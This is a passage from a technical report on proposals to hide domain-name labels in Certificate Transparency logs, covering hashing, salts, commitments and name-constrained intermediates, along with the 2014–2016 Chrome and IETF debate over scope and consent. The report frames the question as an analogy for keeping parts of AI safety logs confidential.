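# Redaction in Certificate Transparency and the confidentiality of AI safety logs

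## What a certificate log publishes, and why private names appear in it

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Google created it after a series of failures at the companies that issue those certificates. Anyone can read the logs, and nobody can delete an entry without leaving evidence, so bad certificates can be discovered. The logs also publish every domain name that a certificate covers, including names that owners wanted to keep private, and some owners and issuers asked for a way to hide part of each name. The same conflict would arise in an AI safety log, an append-only record of an AI developer's safety evaluations, decisions and incidents, because developers would have reasons to withhold some of the content. This report covers the certificate dispute first because engineers wrote down designs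 for hiding names and debated them in public.

### Certificates and the companies that issue them

A browser that connects to a bank's website needs some assurance that the server belongs to the bank. The server provides it by presenting a certificate, a short signed file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic public key, and showing that it holds the matching private key. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to certify which key belongs to which name, signs the certificate. Before signing, the CA checks that the applicant controls the name, for instance by asking the applicant to publish a random value in the domain's records in DNS, the directory that maps names to servers.

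Each browser carries a list of root certificates, which belong to the CAs it trusts. According to the Certificate Transparency project's guide, CAs keep the private keys for these roots in vault-like facilities and use them to sign intermediate certificates. The keys of the intermediate certificates then sign the certificates of websites. The browser follows this chain of signatures up from the website's certificate, and accepts the certificate if every signature is valid and the chain ends at a root on its list.

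That check does not consider which CA the domain's owner chose. Even if a bank buys all its certificates from one careful CA, a browser would accept a certificate for the bank's name from nearly any other trusted CA. Owners can publish a DNS record naming the CAs that may issue for them, but CAs check that record and browsers do not, so it gives little protection against a CA that an attacker has broken into. Ayer explains in *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate* that an attacker can use an unauthorised certificate to intercept connections that users believe are secure. Misissuance means issuing a certificate that the domain's owner did not authorise, or that breaks the issuing rules. MDN's *Certificate Transparency* lists the cases that formed the background to CT in 2013, including the 2011 breach of the CA DigiNotar and a Malaysian CA's issuance of certificates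 with weak 512-bit keys.

Before CT, domain owners had no systematic way to learn that a stranger held a certificate for their name. To fix this, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) proposed in *Certificate Transparency* that CAs submit every certificate to public logs, browsers refuse certificates without evidence of logging, and owners read the logs. A CA can still misissue a certificate under this scheme, but it can't easily get browsers to accept the certificate while hiding it from the owner.

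### The life of one log entry

Suppose the owner of example.com wants a certificate for an internal server called secret.example.com. That name has three labels, the parts between the dots. The last two form the registered domain, example.com, and its owner alone decides which names exist under it. Engineers write the registered domain as eTLD+1, for "effective top-level domain plus one label". Sleevi (2016), in *Policy Discussion* on the mailing list for Chrome's CT policy, explained that "effective" accounts for endings such as co.uk, which have two labels but still let unrelated parties register names under them.

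The owner generates a pair of keys and sends the CA a request with the public key and the name. The CA checks that the owner controls the name. The finished certificate should carry evidence of logging, but a log can only accept something that already exists. CAs therefore log a precertificate first, a signed preview that contains everything the certificate will contain, plus a "poison extension" that makes browsers reject it. Under the rules that Laurie and colleagues wrote, the CA's signature on a precertificate is binding, so signing one for a name the CA had no right to certify counts as misissuance even if the CA never issues the certificate.

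The CA then sends the precertificate and the chain of certificates above it to several logs. Each log's server checks that the chain leads to a root it accepts, which keeps out spam and ties the entry to a particular CA. The server immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is the log's promise to include the certificate within a fixed period called the Maximum Merge Delay. For most of CT's history, this period has usually been 24 hours. Logs return a promise first because CAs issue certificates in seconds and can't wait for the finished entry. The blog Educated Guesswork describes a wait of up to a day as an emergency for a live site whose certificate has just expired. DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, announced that logs built to a newer design may take at most one minute, so that people can detect certificates faster.

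Next the CA copies the SCTs into the certificate, signs it and delivers it. When an employee's browser connects to secret.example.com, the server presents the certificate, and the browser verifies each SCT's signature with the log's public key, without having to contact the log. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two different logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one. The SCTs must come from at least two log operators, so one dishonest operator cannot supply all the SCTs a certificate needs.

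Until this year, a CA could issue a publicly trusted certificate without logging it if the customer accepted that Chrome would reject it. Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required CAs on Chrome's list to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate. DigiCert (2026), a large CA, told customers that from 1 June it would log all public certificates and remove the opt-out setting.

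The log's server adds the entry to the published record within the merge delay, and a monitor finds it. A monitor is anyone who reads a log to look for entries that should not be there, often a service that domain owners subscribe to. The monitor downloads each new entry, confirms that the entries match what the log has signed, and searches them for its customers' domains. It then notifies the owner of example.com that a CA has logged a certificate for secret.example.com. The owner compares this certificate with those the company has requested and finds a match. If nobody at the company had requested it, the owner could demand that the CA revoke it, or take the matter to the browser makers who decide which CAs to trust.

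Two limits follow from this sequence. Even when the log runs properly, a misissued certificate can work for up to the merge delay before anyone outside can see it. The scheme also depends on someone checking the log, because an SCT shows only that the owner will have a chance to notice a bad certificate, not that the certificate is good.

### Hashes, commitments and the tree

A hash function makes the record hard to alter. It turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. The logs that Laurie and colleagues specified use one called SHA-256, whose output is 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, or a way to recover a text from its hash other than by guessing texts and hashing each guess.

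Short texts are easy to guess from their hashes. If someone publishes the hash of a four-digit label, a reader can hash all 10,000 possibilities in well under a second and find the match. Stradling and Messeri (2017), in *Certificate Transparency*, a draft design for hiding labels, warned owners that predictable labels such as "www" or strings of digits would get only "a thin layer of obfuscation". The standard remedy is a salt, a piece of random data hashed together with the text. As long as the salt stays secret, a reader cannot test guesses, because each guess would need the right salt too.

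A salted hash can serve as a commitment, a published value that fixes a hidden text. The publisher can later reveal the text and the salt, and anyone can hash them together and compare the result with the published value. The publisher cannot swap in a different text, because nobody can find another one that produces the same value. An unsalted hash also fixes the text, but it hides the text only if nobody can guess it.

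CT logs use hashes to fix their entries and make no attempt to hide them. Each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure in which every value above the bottom row is the hash of the two values beneath it. Here is a log with seven entries, where h4 is the hash of entry 4, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined together, and so on up to a single value, the root:

```
                    root
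                 /        \
            h1234          h567
           /     \        /    \
        h12      h34    h56     h7
       /  \     /  \    /  \     |
      h1  h2   h3  h4  h5  h6    |
      |   |    |   |   |   |     |
      1   2    3   4   5   6     7
```

If secret.example.com is entry 4, the log's server proves that the entry is in the log by supplying h3, h12 and h567. The reader hashes the entry to get h4, then joins it with h3 to get h34, with h12 to get h1234, and with h567 to get the root. If this matches the root the log has signed, the entry is in the tree. The proof grows very slowly with the size of the log, and for a billion entries it needs about 30 hashes.

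A similar calculation shows that a log has only grown. A monitor might save the signed root, h1234, when the log has four entries. When the log has seven, the server supplies h567 and the monitor hashes the two together. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. If the operator had deleted or edited entry 4, h4 would have changed, and so would h34, h1234 and the root. The operator could then find no value that, combined with the old root, produces the new one. The old root carries the log's signature, so the operator cannot deny having issued it.

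A dishonest operator can still cheat in one way, by keeping two trees and showing one to the victim's monitor and the other to everybody else. Laurie and colleagues expected people who read logs to compare the signed roots they had received, and two conflicting roots from one log would prove cheating. But *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a later revision by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, left methods for such comparison outside the specification and concluded that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Google covers part of this gap. Under Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, it tests whether a log is consistent from every point of view before Chrome accepts it, and continues to query it afterwards.

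Operators do shut down whole logs. Each newer log accepts only certificates that expire within a set range of dates, and its operator can retire it once that range has passed. Roos (2026), in *DigiCert*, announced that DigiCert would switch off a group of old logs on 4 June. The next day another engineer asked for a copy of one set for a public archive, which had already captured the rest. Closing a log doesn't help an owner who regrets an entry, because the rules forbid log operators to put conditions on copying and the contents have spread long before the log closes.

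### What the entry gives away

The log holds the whole domain name because its signatures depend on it. When a log issues an SCT, it signs data that includes the body of the certificate, with every domain name in it. The browser strips the SCTs from the certificate it receives to recover that same body, then checks the log's signature against it. That certificate has to contain "secret.example.com" in full so that the browser can match it to the site. If the CA had blanked out "secret" in the precertificate and changed nothing else, the two bodies would differ and the check would fail. Hiding a label therefore requires new rules in browsers as well as at CAs. A CA also cannot keep a name out of the logs on its own, since anyone who finds a certificate may submit it to a log.

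Owners get public certificates for servers with private names because it is convenient. Every ordinary device already trusts the public CAs, whereas a company that runs its own CA has to install that CA's root on each machine. Stradling and Messeri observed that owners commonly use public certificates even for servers that only their private network can reach.

The harm to the owner depends on which name is published. If a company's entries included vpn, payroll-test and backup-db under its domain, anyone could learn part of the layout of its internal network without sending a packet to it. Ayer adds that some public sites must stay secret until a certain date because their names would reveal a new product or a corporate acquisition. DigiCert's customers gave branding, privacy and network security as their reasons for staying out of the logs. Competitors and reporters can get the same alert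 as the owner, also within a day.

Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency for Site Operators* argues that logging often changes little, because research projects that scan the internet were already collecting certificates, and many of these names could already be detected. That is a fair point about public web servers, but a much weaker one about servers behind a company firewall, whose certificates outside scanners can't collect. The servers Stradling and Messeri had in mind included these.

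They also pointed out that someone looking for suspect certificates mainly needs the registered domain. An entry that read "?.example.com" would still alert the owner of example.com that a CA had issued something, while keeping the word "secret" hidden. But if redaction goes a little further, the log stops working. Sleevi gave the example of an entry for "*.?.com", from which no owner of a .com domain could tell whose name the certificate covered. The question for certificates, and later for AI safety logs, is whether a publisher can hide part of an entry and still let outsiders detect what the log is meant to reveal.

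## How domain names were to be hidden in log entries

Between 2014 and 2017, engineers at CAs and at Google worked out several ways to keep the word "secret" out of the log entry for secret.example.com. A stranger who read the log was supposed to learn only the example.com part of the name. Deleting the word was easy, but browsers and domain owners still had to be able to use the log. The browser, which sees the full name in the certificate, had to confirm that the log had signed an entry for that exact certificate. The owner of example.com had to be able to recognise an entry for a certificate that nobody at the company had requested.

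Messeri, in *trans*, a set of slides for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the CT standard, listed four designs in the order in which the engineers tried them. For secret.example.com, the log would have shown one of these:

```
?.example.com
HASH(secret).example.com
HASH(salt || secret).example.com    (salt in the precertificate)
HASH(salt || secret).example.com    (salt only in the final certificate)
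```

The sign || joins one text to the next. Messeri added that the engineers had not agreed on which designs were practical, and that CAs and browser makers were both unhappy.

### A question mark in place of the label

The first proposal, suggested by Rob Stradling of the CA Comodo, was to replace a certificate's private labels with the placeholder PRIVATE in the precertificate. Andrews (2014) discussed it in *Masking of private subdomains*, a message from Symantec to the IETF's mailing list. According to the IETF's *State of Redaction*, the draft of CT's second version included redaction from 16 April 2014. The engineers later changed the placeholder to one question mark for each hidden label, so top.secret.example.com became ?.?.example.com.

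A question mark hides a label completely, because nothing in the entry depends on the hidden word and guessing can't recover it. The entry still shows the registered domain, the CA and the certificate's serial number. In Andrews's description, the monitor reports the serial number to the domain's owner, who looks for it among the certificates the company has bought from that CA. This works well if the company keeps one complete list, which is hard to do when departments buy certificates without telling each other.

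The browser has a harder task, because it has to mask exactly what the CA masked before it can check the log's signature. Stradling (2014), in *Masking of private subdomains*, replied to Andrews that a browser without a hint would need trial and error. For top.secret.example.com, it would check the signature against the full name, then PRIVATE.secret.example.com, then PRIVATE.example.com, then PRIVATE.com. The attempts multiply when a certificate covers many names, and ten names with four possibilities each make about a million combinations. Stradling therefore wanted each certificate to list how many labels the CA had masked in each name.

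With that list, the browser can rebuild the precertificate in one attempt. But several full certificates could still match a single precertificate, which is a worse problem that the *State of Redaction* slides record. Suppose a contractor runs test.example.com, and the company expects to see a redacted entry for it. The CA logs ?.example.com with the contractor's public key. It then signs one certificate for test.example.com and another for www.example.com, with every other field identical. The browser masks the first label in each, gets the same precertificate, and accepts the same SCTs for both. The contractor's key now works for the company's main website, but the log contains only the entry the company expected.

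A CA would have to break the rules to do this, since the two certificates would share a serial number, but CT exists to catch CAs that do so. Peter Bowen, who took part in both the IETF and Chrome discussions, asked on the same slides that anyone holding a precertificate and a certificate be able to confirm that no other certificate fits the precertificate. A question mark can't meet that requirement because it fits every label.

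### A hash of the label

In April 2016, in the discussion that Sleevi had opened on the Chrome mailing list, Stradling revived an older idea of Bowen's that the CA replace the label with its hash. Stradling wanted fewer false alarms. Sleevi had described a monitoring service that watches www.example.com while an outside network runs cdn.example.com and a marketing firm runs demo.example.com, each choosing its own CA. An entry for ?.example.com could belong to any of these servers, so the service would have to raise an alarm each time. If the entry contained a hash instead, the service could hash "www" and ignore the entry if the two values differed.

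Hashing also stops the contractor's trick. An entry with the hash of "test" does not fit a certificate for www.example.com.

Unfortunately, everyone else can run the same test as the monitoring service. Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues (2017), in *Certificate Transparency with Privacy*, rejected plain hashes for this reason, since domain names contain very little randomness. The cost of guessing a label is easy to estimate. Assume an attacker who can compute ten billion hashes a second, and labels made of the 26 letters and ten digits:

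| What the attacker tries | Number of guesses | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| A list of common labels | 1 million | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Every label of 8 characters | 2.8 trillion | about 5 minutes |
| Every label of 12 characters | 4.7 × 10^18 | about 15 years |
| Every label of 16 characters | 8.0 × 10^24 | about 25 million years |

In the last two rows, the owner is protected only if the label is random. Administrators usually choose names that their colleagues can remember and type, and a long label made of two ordinary words can be found by searching through pairs of words. A list of a million words gives a trillion pairs, which take 100 seconds to search.

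Stradling conceded that "www" and "mail" would be trivial to recover, but thought such obvious labels usually did not need hiding. This is true of "www", since few owners care whether strangers know they have a web server. But "vpn" and "payroll" are just as easy to guess, and they are the sort of name an owner would want to hide.

An unsalted hash of "payroll" is also the same for every company, so an attacker can compute one table of a million hashes and check it against every redacted entry in every log.

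### A salt that anyone can read

Less than half an hour after his first message, Stradling suggested adding the certificate's serial number as a salt after the label. Sleevi objected to the order. Some hash functions, including SHA-256, process their input from start to end, so an attacker might process "www" once, store the intermediate state, and continue from there with each serial number. For short labels this would have saved little work, because SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time and the label and serial number would fit in one block. Stradling agreed anyway that the salt should come first.

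The January 2017 draft by Stradling and Messeri put the salt first and used a different public value. Its formula for a hidden label is:

```
REDACT(label) = prefix || BASE32(index || LABELHASH(keyid_len || keyid || label_len || label))
```

Reading from the inside outwards, the terms are:

- `label` is the text to hide, here "secret". Capital and small letters count as different.
- `label_len` is the length of the label, written in one byte.
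- `keyid` is the key identifier, a value in the certificate that identifies its public key and is usually a hash of that key. It acts as the salt.
- `keyid_len` is the length of the key identifier, also in one byte. The two lengths mark where each part ends. Without them, "ab" followed by "c" would produce the same input as "a" followed by "bc".
- `LABELHASH` is the hash function.
- `index` is a one-byte number for the hash function the CA used, taken from a public registry, so that others can repeat the calculation.
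- `BASE32` converts the resulting bytes into letters and the digits 2 to 7, which can appear in a domain name.
- `prefix` is a question mark, which shows that the CA has redacted the label.

With SHA-256, the hidden label becomes a question mark followed by 53 characters, whatever the length of the original. The 2017 draft did not allow CAs to redact the asterisk in a wildcard name.

Stradling and Messeri also simplified the browser's work. A normal certificate lists its domain names in a field called subjectAltName. Under their design, the CA leaves this field out of the precertificate and adds a second field, redactedSubjectAltName, with the same names in redacted form. The final certificate contains both. A browser that receives it proceeds as follows:

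1. It checks that both fields list the same number of names.
2. It compares the names pair by pair, in order. The two names in a pair must have the same number of labels, and each label must either be identical in both or turn into its partner when the browser applies REDACT to it.
3. If any comparison fails, it treats the certificate as non-compliant.
4. If they all succeed, it deletes subjectAltName, along with the SCTs, and has the body that the log signed.
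5. It verifies the log's signature on that body.

The browser no longer has to work out which labels the CA masked, because the masked names come with the certificate. The second step ties the log entry to a single set of names, so the contractor's certificate for www.example.com would fail at that step.

The owner of example.com can still test labels by combining the key identifier, which is in the precertificate, with each server name the company uses and checking whether any result matches the entry. If "www" matches and the company did not order the certificate, the owner knows that somebody can impersonate the main site.

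But the key identifier is public, so an attacker can do the same. The salt makes a precomputed table useless, because the hash of "payroll" differs from one key to the next. It does not slow down an attack on a single entry. Testing a million common labels against one entry still takes 0.1 milliseconds, and testing them against a million different entries takes 100 seconds. Tom Ritter, another participant in the Chrome discussion, compared hashed labels to NSEC3, a feature of DNS that hashes names to make it harder for strangers to list everything in a domain. The comparison is about right, because hashing labels hinders casual readers and anyone collecting names in bulk but won't stop a person who is interested in one company.

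The formula also reveals information in smaller ways. The CA hashes each label separately, so an attacker can guess "top" and "secret" with two passes through a word list instead of searching every pair. If the owner renews a certificate without changing the key, the hidden label stays the same, so a reader can see that both entries are for the same name. Using the serial number in the formula instead of the key would have avoided this, since each certificate gets a new serial number.

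Besides warning owners about predictable labels, Stradling and Messeri advised CAs to refuse requests to redact a label if redaction would be futile. They also advised owners to keep private labels out of public DNS and to avoid publicly trusted certificates for private domains. An owner who followed the latter advice would not need redaction.

### A salt that only visitors receive

The draft included a note about possibly switching to a proposal by Andrew Ayer. The CA would hash the label with a random salt and put the salt in the final certificate, but not in the precertificate. A browser that connects to the server would receive the salt and could check the hash. Someone with only the log entry would not have the salt, so they could not check even a common guess like "www". If the salt is 16 random bytes, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible salts for each guess at the label.

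The domain owner has the salt for every certificate it ordered, because the salt is included in the certificate, but not for certificates that somebody else ordered. If such a certificate appears in the log, the owner can tell that the entry is not on its own list, but not whether the hidden label is "www" or the name of a test server that one department forgot to report. The salt thus hides the label in a fraudulent entry from the owner as well as from an attacker. To learn the label, the owner would have to get the full certificate from the CA, possibly the same CA that had made the mistake. This dependence became one of the main objections to redaction.

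Eskandarian and colleagues turned the same idea into a more careful design. They proposed it to the IETF in March 2017, and Messeri was one of the four authors. It uses a commitment to the label. For secret.example.com, the procedure is:

1. The owner picks a random value r and computes a commitment C to the label "secret".
2. The owner sends the CA the label, the registered domain, C and r.
3. The CA checks that C is correct and sends the log a precertificate with only example.com and C.
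4. The log returns an SCT that covers example.com and C.
5. The CA puts "secret" and r into the final certificate.
6. A visitor's browser uses r to check that C is a commitment to "secret".

A stranger reading the log learns only that the entry belongs to some subdomain of example.com. The CA cannot reuse an SCT for a different name, because it would have to find another label that fits the same C. The owner cannot falsely accuse an honest log of dropping an entry, because every genuine SCT carries the log's signature.

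Under the proposal, monitors would count entries. The owner tells its monitoring service how many private subdomains it has registered, and if the number in the logs differs, either somebody has obtained an extra certificate or a log operator has withheld one. This test seems fragile for a large company. Every renewal adds an entry, so the service needs a running total of certificates rather than servers, and an extra certificate could go unnoticed if another department cancelled an order in the same week. An owner that generates its own commitments could do better by keeping a list of them and treating any other value under example.com as suspicious, though it still couldn't read the suspicious entry.

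The cryptography adds very little overhead, only one commitment for each name and a few extra bytes in the certificate. The changes to software and procedures would be a larger burden. Owners would have to generate commitments when they request certificates, CAs and logs would have to handle a new kind of name, and every browser that enforces CT would need the extra check.

Hidden names also make it harder to catch dishonest logs. If a browser finds that a log has signed an SCT but left out the certificate, it would normally report the SCT to the browser's maker, and the report could reveal the private name. The same paper offers a zero-knowledge proof that some SCT is missing from the log, without showing which one. In a prototype on a laptop, the proof took about five seconds to create and 2.3 seconds to check, and it was 333 kilobytes long. Browsers would rarely need such a proof, so the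 delay is tolerable. Logs would also have to add 480 to 1,791 bytes of signatures to each entry, depending on the signature scheme. The harder problem is that an investigator learns only that a log has dropped something. The paper therefore describes a variant that also reveals a hash of the missing SCT, so that other browsers can reject the certificate if they meet it.

Two weeks after the commitment proposal, Tarah Wheeler and Peter Bowen proposed another design. According to the *State of Redaction* slides, it resembled the question-mark version of May 2016 but tied each precertificate to one certificate. It could also hide numeric internet addresses. According to the same slides, browsers would need significantly more complex code to rebuild the certificate.

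### Encrypting the label to the owner

In April 2016, Adam Langley, who co-wrote the original CT specification, proposed a way for a domain's owner to read redacted entries that strangers could not. An owner who wanted redaction would publish a public key in the domain's DNS records. The CA would encrypt the hidden labels with that key and put the result in the precertificate. Whoever held the matching private key could then decrypt every redacted entry for the domain, including entries for certificates the owner never ordered.

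In theory this solves the problem that a secret salt creates, but Langley himself set out the drawbacks. The IETF would have to specify the encryption and a new certificate field. Owners would lose their private keys or use the example key from the instructions. A company that bought a domain would not have the previous owner's key, so it could not read the entries for certificates that might still work.

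Langley also pointed out that an auditor could not tell whether the encrypted text really contained the labels. This problem is more serious than the lost keys, because the CA writes the encrypted text and could encrypt the wrong thing by mistake or nonsense on purpose. The owner would discover that the text was useless and could complain, but would still not know the name. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the CA had encrypted the right labels, though Langley thought CAs probably could not implement one.

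He considered a central authority that would issue decryption keys to whoever currently controlled a domain. That would help a new owner, but somebody would have to run the authority and everyone would have to trust it. He called the idea "probably a non-starter". He leaned towards a much cruder rule, a list of common labels such as "www", "mail" and "ns" that no CA could redact. Owners would then know that a redacted entry did not cover their most important servers, provided the CA had followed the rule. Outsiders could check compliance only where the certificate was publicly visible, so the CA's auditors would have to examine samples of the rest.

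### Logging the issuer instead of the certificate

All the designs described so far produce one log entry for each certificate. From April 2014 onwards, the IETF drafts also allowed logging an intermediate certificate in place of the website certificates issued under it. This is safe only if the intermediate can't issue certificates for other people's domains. A name-constrained intermediate lists the domains it may certify, and browsers reject any certificate it signs for other domains.

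Stradling and Messeri set out the conditions. The intermediate's certificate must:

- contain a special marker, which states that its certificates may stay out of the logs;
- list at least one permitted domain, such as example.com;
- exclude every numeric internet address, in both the older and newer formats, so that nobody can use it to certify a server by number.

The CA logs the intermediate certificate once and gets SCTs for it. When a browser connects to secret.example.com, it checks each SCT against the server's certificate and then against any suitable intermediate in the chain. It accepts the SCT if either certificate matches.

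This hides far more than a label. A reader of the log learns that someone can issue unlogged certificates under example.com, but learns nothing about the certificates themselves, including their names, dates and serial numbers. A monitor can check whether the owner asked for the intermediate, but not what is issued from it. If the holder of the intermediate's key issues a certificate for www.example.com to the wrong person, that certificate will never appear in the log. The damage is limited to names under example.com, so the company bears most of the risk of its own secrecy, although visitors to its sites bear some as well.

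In the first version of their separate draft, *CT Domain Label Redaction*, Stradling and Messeri (2016) kept label redaction despite its complexity because they judged that this mechanism and wildcard certificates together still did not cover every case. The 2017 version expired that July without formal standing in the IETF.

Ito and Ramirez (2018), in *Use of Name Redaction for Mass Devices*, compared the options again for makers of cameras, storage boxes and other connected devices. Both worked for SECOM, a Japanese company, and worried that attackers could use the logs as a list of devices to hijack. A wildcard certificate would make thousands of devices share one private key, which anyone might extract from a single camera. Label redaction would give each device its own key without requiring the CA to create new intermediates, but it would only slow down attackers compiling such a list.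 Intermediates would keep the logs small, but would require more work from CAs and new code in browsers.

They added that manufacturers may not want to reveal how many devices they have shipped. Hiding labels does little to conceal this number, because a competitor can still count the entries under the manufacturer's domain. If the log contains only the intermediate certificate, competitors can't count devices this way.

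## Why Chrome and the standards group did not accept redaction

A redacted log entry is useful only if browsers accept the corresponding certificate, and Google's engineers at first gave CAs conflicting accounts of whether Chrome would. In July 2014 Ben Laurie, who had co-written the original CT proposal, told the IETF's list that Google was working towards supporting private labels because CAs considered them important. Two weeks later Rick Andrews of Symantec repeated this on a call with other CAs. Sleevi (2014) corrected him the same day in *Contributing to the issue tracker*, writing that Google was interested in the idea but that Chrome would not recognise private names, or logs that used them, unless its policy changed.

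The question came back in 2016 because the draft of CT's second version, which included redaction, was nearly finished, and because Symantec faced a deadline. After Symantec misissued a series of certificates, Google had announced that from 1 June 2016 Chrome might show errors for new Symantec certificates that were not in the logs. Until then, a Symantec customer who wanted to keep a domain name private could ask the company not to log the certificate.

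### Sleevi's three options

On 31 March 2016 Sleevi asked the readers of Chrome's CT policy list to discuss three possible rules:

- Option 1 was no redaction at all.
- Option 2 was redaction without any rules.
- Option 3 was redaction that left the registered domain and one more label visible.

Sleevi ruled out option 2 immediately, because a CA could then hide so much of a name that no owner would recognise it. Under option 3, a CA could log top.secret.example.com as ?.secret.example.com, but not as ?.?.example.com, and it could hide nothing in secret.example.com. An owner who wanted private names would have to set aside part of the domain, such as internal.example.com, and move the private servers there. Sleevi thought this inconvenience was useful because he feared that owners would otherwise treat redaction as the default, perhaps with encouragement from their CAs.

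He also stated the main objection to option 1, which was that a requirement to publish every name seemed to conflict with how DNS lets the owner of a domain set the rules for everything beneath it.

### What the supporters of redaction wanted

Symantec based its argument on what its customers wanted. Sanjay Modi described companies in finance, technology and retail that used public certificates for staff websites and for test systems, which they wanted to set up like their live ones. His colleague Michael Klieman looked at customers who had opted out of Symantec's default logging and found that most of the names they were protecting had the form secret.example.com, with the private label directly under the registered domain. Option 3 would have forced these companies to rename their servers and change the applications that used the old names. Klieman expected this to slow the adoption of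 CT.

This is good evidence that companies wanted redaction, although it comes from one CA with a deadline to meet, and weaker evidence that they needed it. Nick Lamb, who ran a private CA in his day job, asked whether publishing names had caused any problems. Replies over the following weeks described company policies and preferences, but nobody gave an example of an attacker using a name found in a log.

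Peter Bowen argued more generally, from the principle that owners should not have to expose more of their domain just because they want security. Many companies run two versions of their DNS, so that intranet.example.com resolves only on the office network. Running their own CA is difficult in practice because employees bring their own devices, small businesses lack the IT staff to configure all of them, and some applications carry their own list of trusted CAs. Bowen also knew of very large networks, shared by several organisations, that had no physical connection to the internet. They used public CAs because every member's equipment already trusted them. He saw no compelling reason to publish the names on such networks.

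Bowen distinguished mandatory logging from putting a website on the public internet. An owner who does the latter has chosen to disclose the site and can't expect privacy afterwards. Mandatory logging forces the owner to disclose the name before the site is in use, even for a server that will never be public.

Rich Salz wrote that one could imagine a world in which every name and phone number was public, but that he did not want to live in it. He asked whether private names had to disappear because of "a few bad or incompetent parties". Matt Palmer answered that this was the right trade-off, and that anyone who wanted private names should keep them out of the public certificate system.

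Supporters also argued that redacted certificates were safer than wildcard certificates, which cover every name directly under a domain. A log entry for *.example.com reveals no more to a stranger than one for ?.example.com. But someone who steals a wildcard certificate's key can impersonate every server it covers, whereas a redacted certificate may work for only one name. Bowen thought a ban on redaction would push owners towards wildcards. Sleevi replied that owners could already publish a DNS record forbidding wildcards, but could not forbid redaction or find out what had been redacted. He also preferred that a site seeking privacy bear the security risk itself, and he thought redaction would shift part of that risk to other people.

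### Who would pay for it

Jacob Hoffman-Andrews, who spoke for the free CA Let's Encrypt, based his argument on this last point. He argued that redaction would give companies private names and CAs an appealing product, while the public would gain nothing and have to depend on a more complicated CT. Let's Encrypt had logged all of its 1.5 million certificates and would not redact even if the standard allowed it. He exaggerated in saying that the public would gain nothing, since a company's customers are better off if attackers know less about its network. But he was right that redaction would burden most of the people relying on the logs, who have no private names to protect.

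Hoffman-Andrews later raised another difficulty. Researchers could scan the internet and submit the certificates they found to logs, and nobody could undo a submission. If a CA had redacted a name, would a researcher who submitted the full certificate be violating the owner's privacy?

Eric Mill, who worked for the US government but was speaking for himself, predicted from experience that IT departments would choose whatever option hid their domain names and never think about it again. Each department would then hide its certificates from the rest of its own organisation to hinder an attacker who could probably find the names in other ways, such as reverse DNS lookups. His argument that organisations would lose sight of their own certificates was stronger than his argument that attackers would find the names anyway, because outside scans miss servers behind a firewall.

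Lamb distrusted the CAs that would carry out redaction. He had seen them make every sort of mistake with new standards, claim that the rules were too difficult, and then keep breaking them to avoid disappointing customers. He thought a complete ban would be the easiest rule for them to get right. In response to Bowen's point about disconnected networks, he compared their operators to a football team that wants Wimbledon to enlarge its tennis courts when there are dozens of football pitches nearby.

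The discussion gradually narrowed to questions that Sleevi grouped under scope (how much of a name a CA may hide), consent (whose permission the CA needs), and recourse (what an affected party can do when a redacted entry looks wrong). Neither side could settle the matter by appealing to privacy or transparency in general.

### Scope: a test server or the main website?

According to Sleevi, several domain operators had told Google they were worried about entries for ?.example.com, since each could be for a test server or for www.example.com.

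Lamb gave an example in which Alice runs www.example.com and Bob's team may get certificates for staging1.example.com and staging2.example.com. Somebody on Bob's team gets a certificate for www.example.com as a test. The log shows only ?.example.com, so the certificate looks like one for another staging server and nobody investigates. Later, a team member reveals at a conference that the key for the company's main website is on a laptop. If the log had shown the whole name, Alice could have found the certificate within about a day.

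Option 3 would fix this case. A CA could not hide the "www" in www.example.com, and if Bob's servers moved to names under test.example.com, Alice could safely ignore any entry for ?.test.example.com. Option 3 would also help someone who had just bought the domain. If the previous owner had left many entries for ?.internal.example.com, the new owner could avoid that part of the domain and put their servers under corp.example.com.

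Andrew Ayer objected that option 3 would only move the problem down a level. Suppose a division of the company uses sub.example.com and pays an outside firm to run mail.sub.example.com. When monitoring the logs, the division would not know how to interpret an entry for ?.sub.example.com. CAs could also still default to hiding as much as the rule allowed. Sleevi agreed with this criticism.

Klieman argued that the scope of redaction should be up to the site owner, because only an organisation that chose to redact would lose information. Sleevi disagreed: "Anyone can monitor a domain; only a site owner can determine misissuance." Independent researchers check the logs for anomalies and warn the affected owners, many of whom may not be watching the logs themselves. A researcher who sees an unusual certificate for www.example.com has a reason to call the company, but has very little reason to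 call about a redacted entry for ?.example.com, since it could easily be for an unannounced product.

Researchers also look for careless CAs. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction*, a wiki page that collects the arguments of both sides, recalls that several CAs had failed to check names properly and let through spaces or invalid characters. Nobody could have detected these errors behind a question mark. Supporters replied on the same page that redaction would leave every other field visible, so monitors would still find nearly all violations of the issuing rules. This seems right for violations such as weak keys. It is less reassuring about names, which are the main thing that CT allows owners to check. (Neither argument is Mozilla's official position. Markham (2017), in *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction*, announced the page to CAs and browser makers, and anyone could edit it.)

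A rule on scope could also hide too little. The wiki page describes a company, Contoso, that plans to launch a secret product at its own new domain, example.com. Company policy requires all certificates to come from "Contoso Ltd Managed CA", so even an entry for ?.example.com would connect the new domain to Contoso. To conceal the connection, the CA would have to log ?.com, which only option 2 would allow.

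Håvard Molland of the browser maker Opera suggested limiting redaction by network instead of by name. A browser would accept a redacted certificate only from a server with a private internet address, so nobody could use one to deceive the general public. But some companies use public addresses on their internal networks. Sleevi added that a server with both kinds of address would seem to fail at random, depending on which one the browser used.

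### Consent: why a CA's word was not enough

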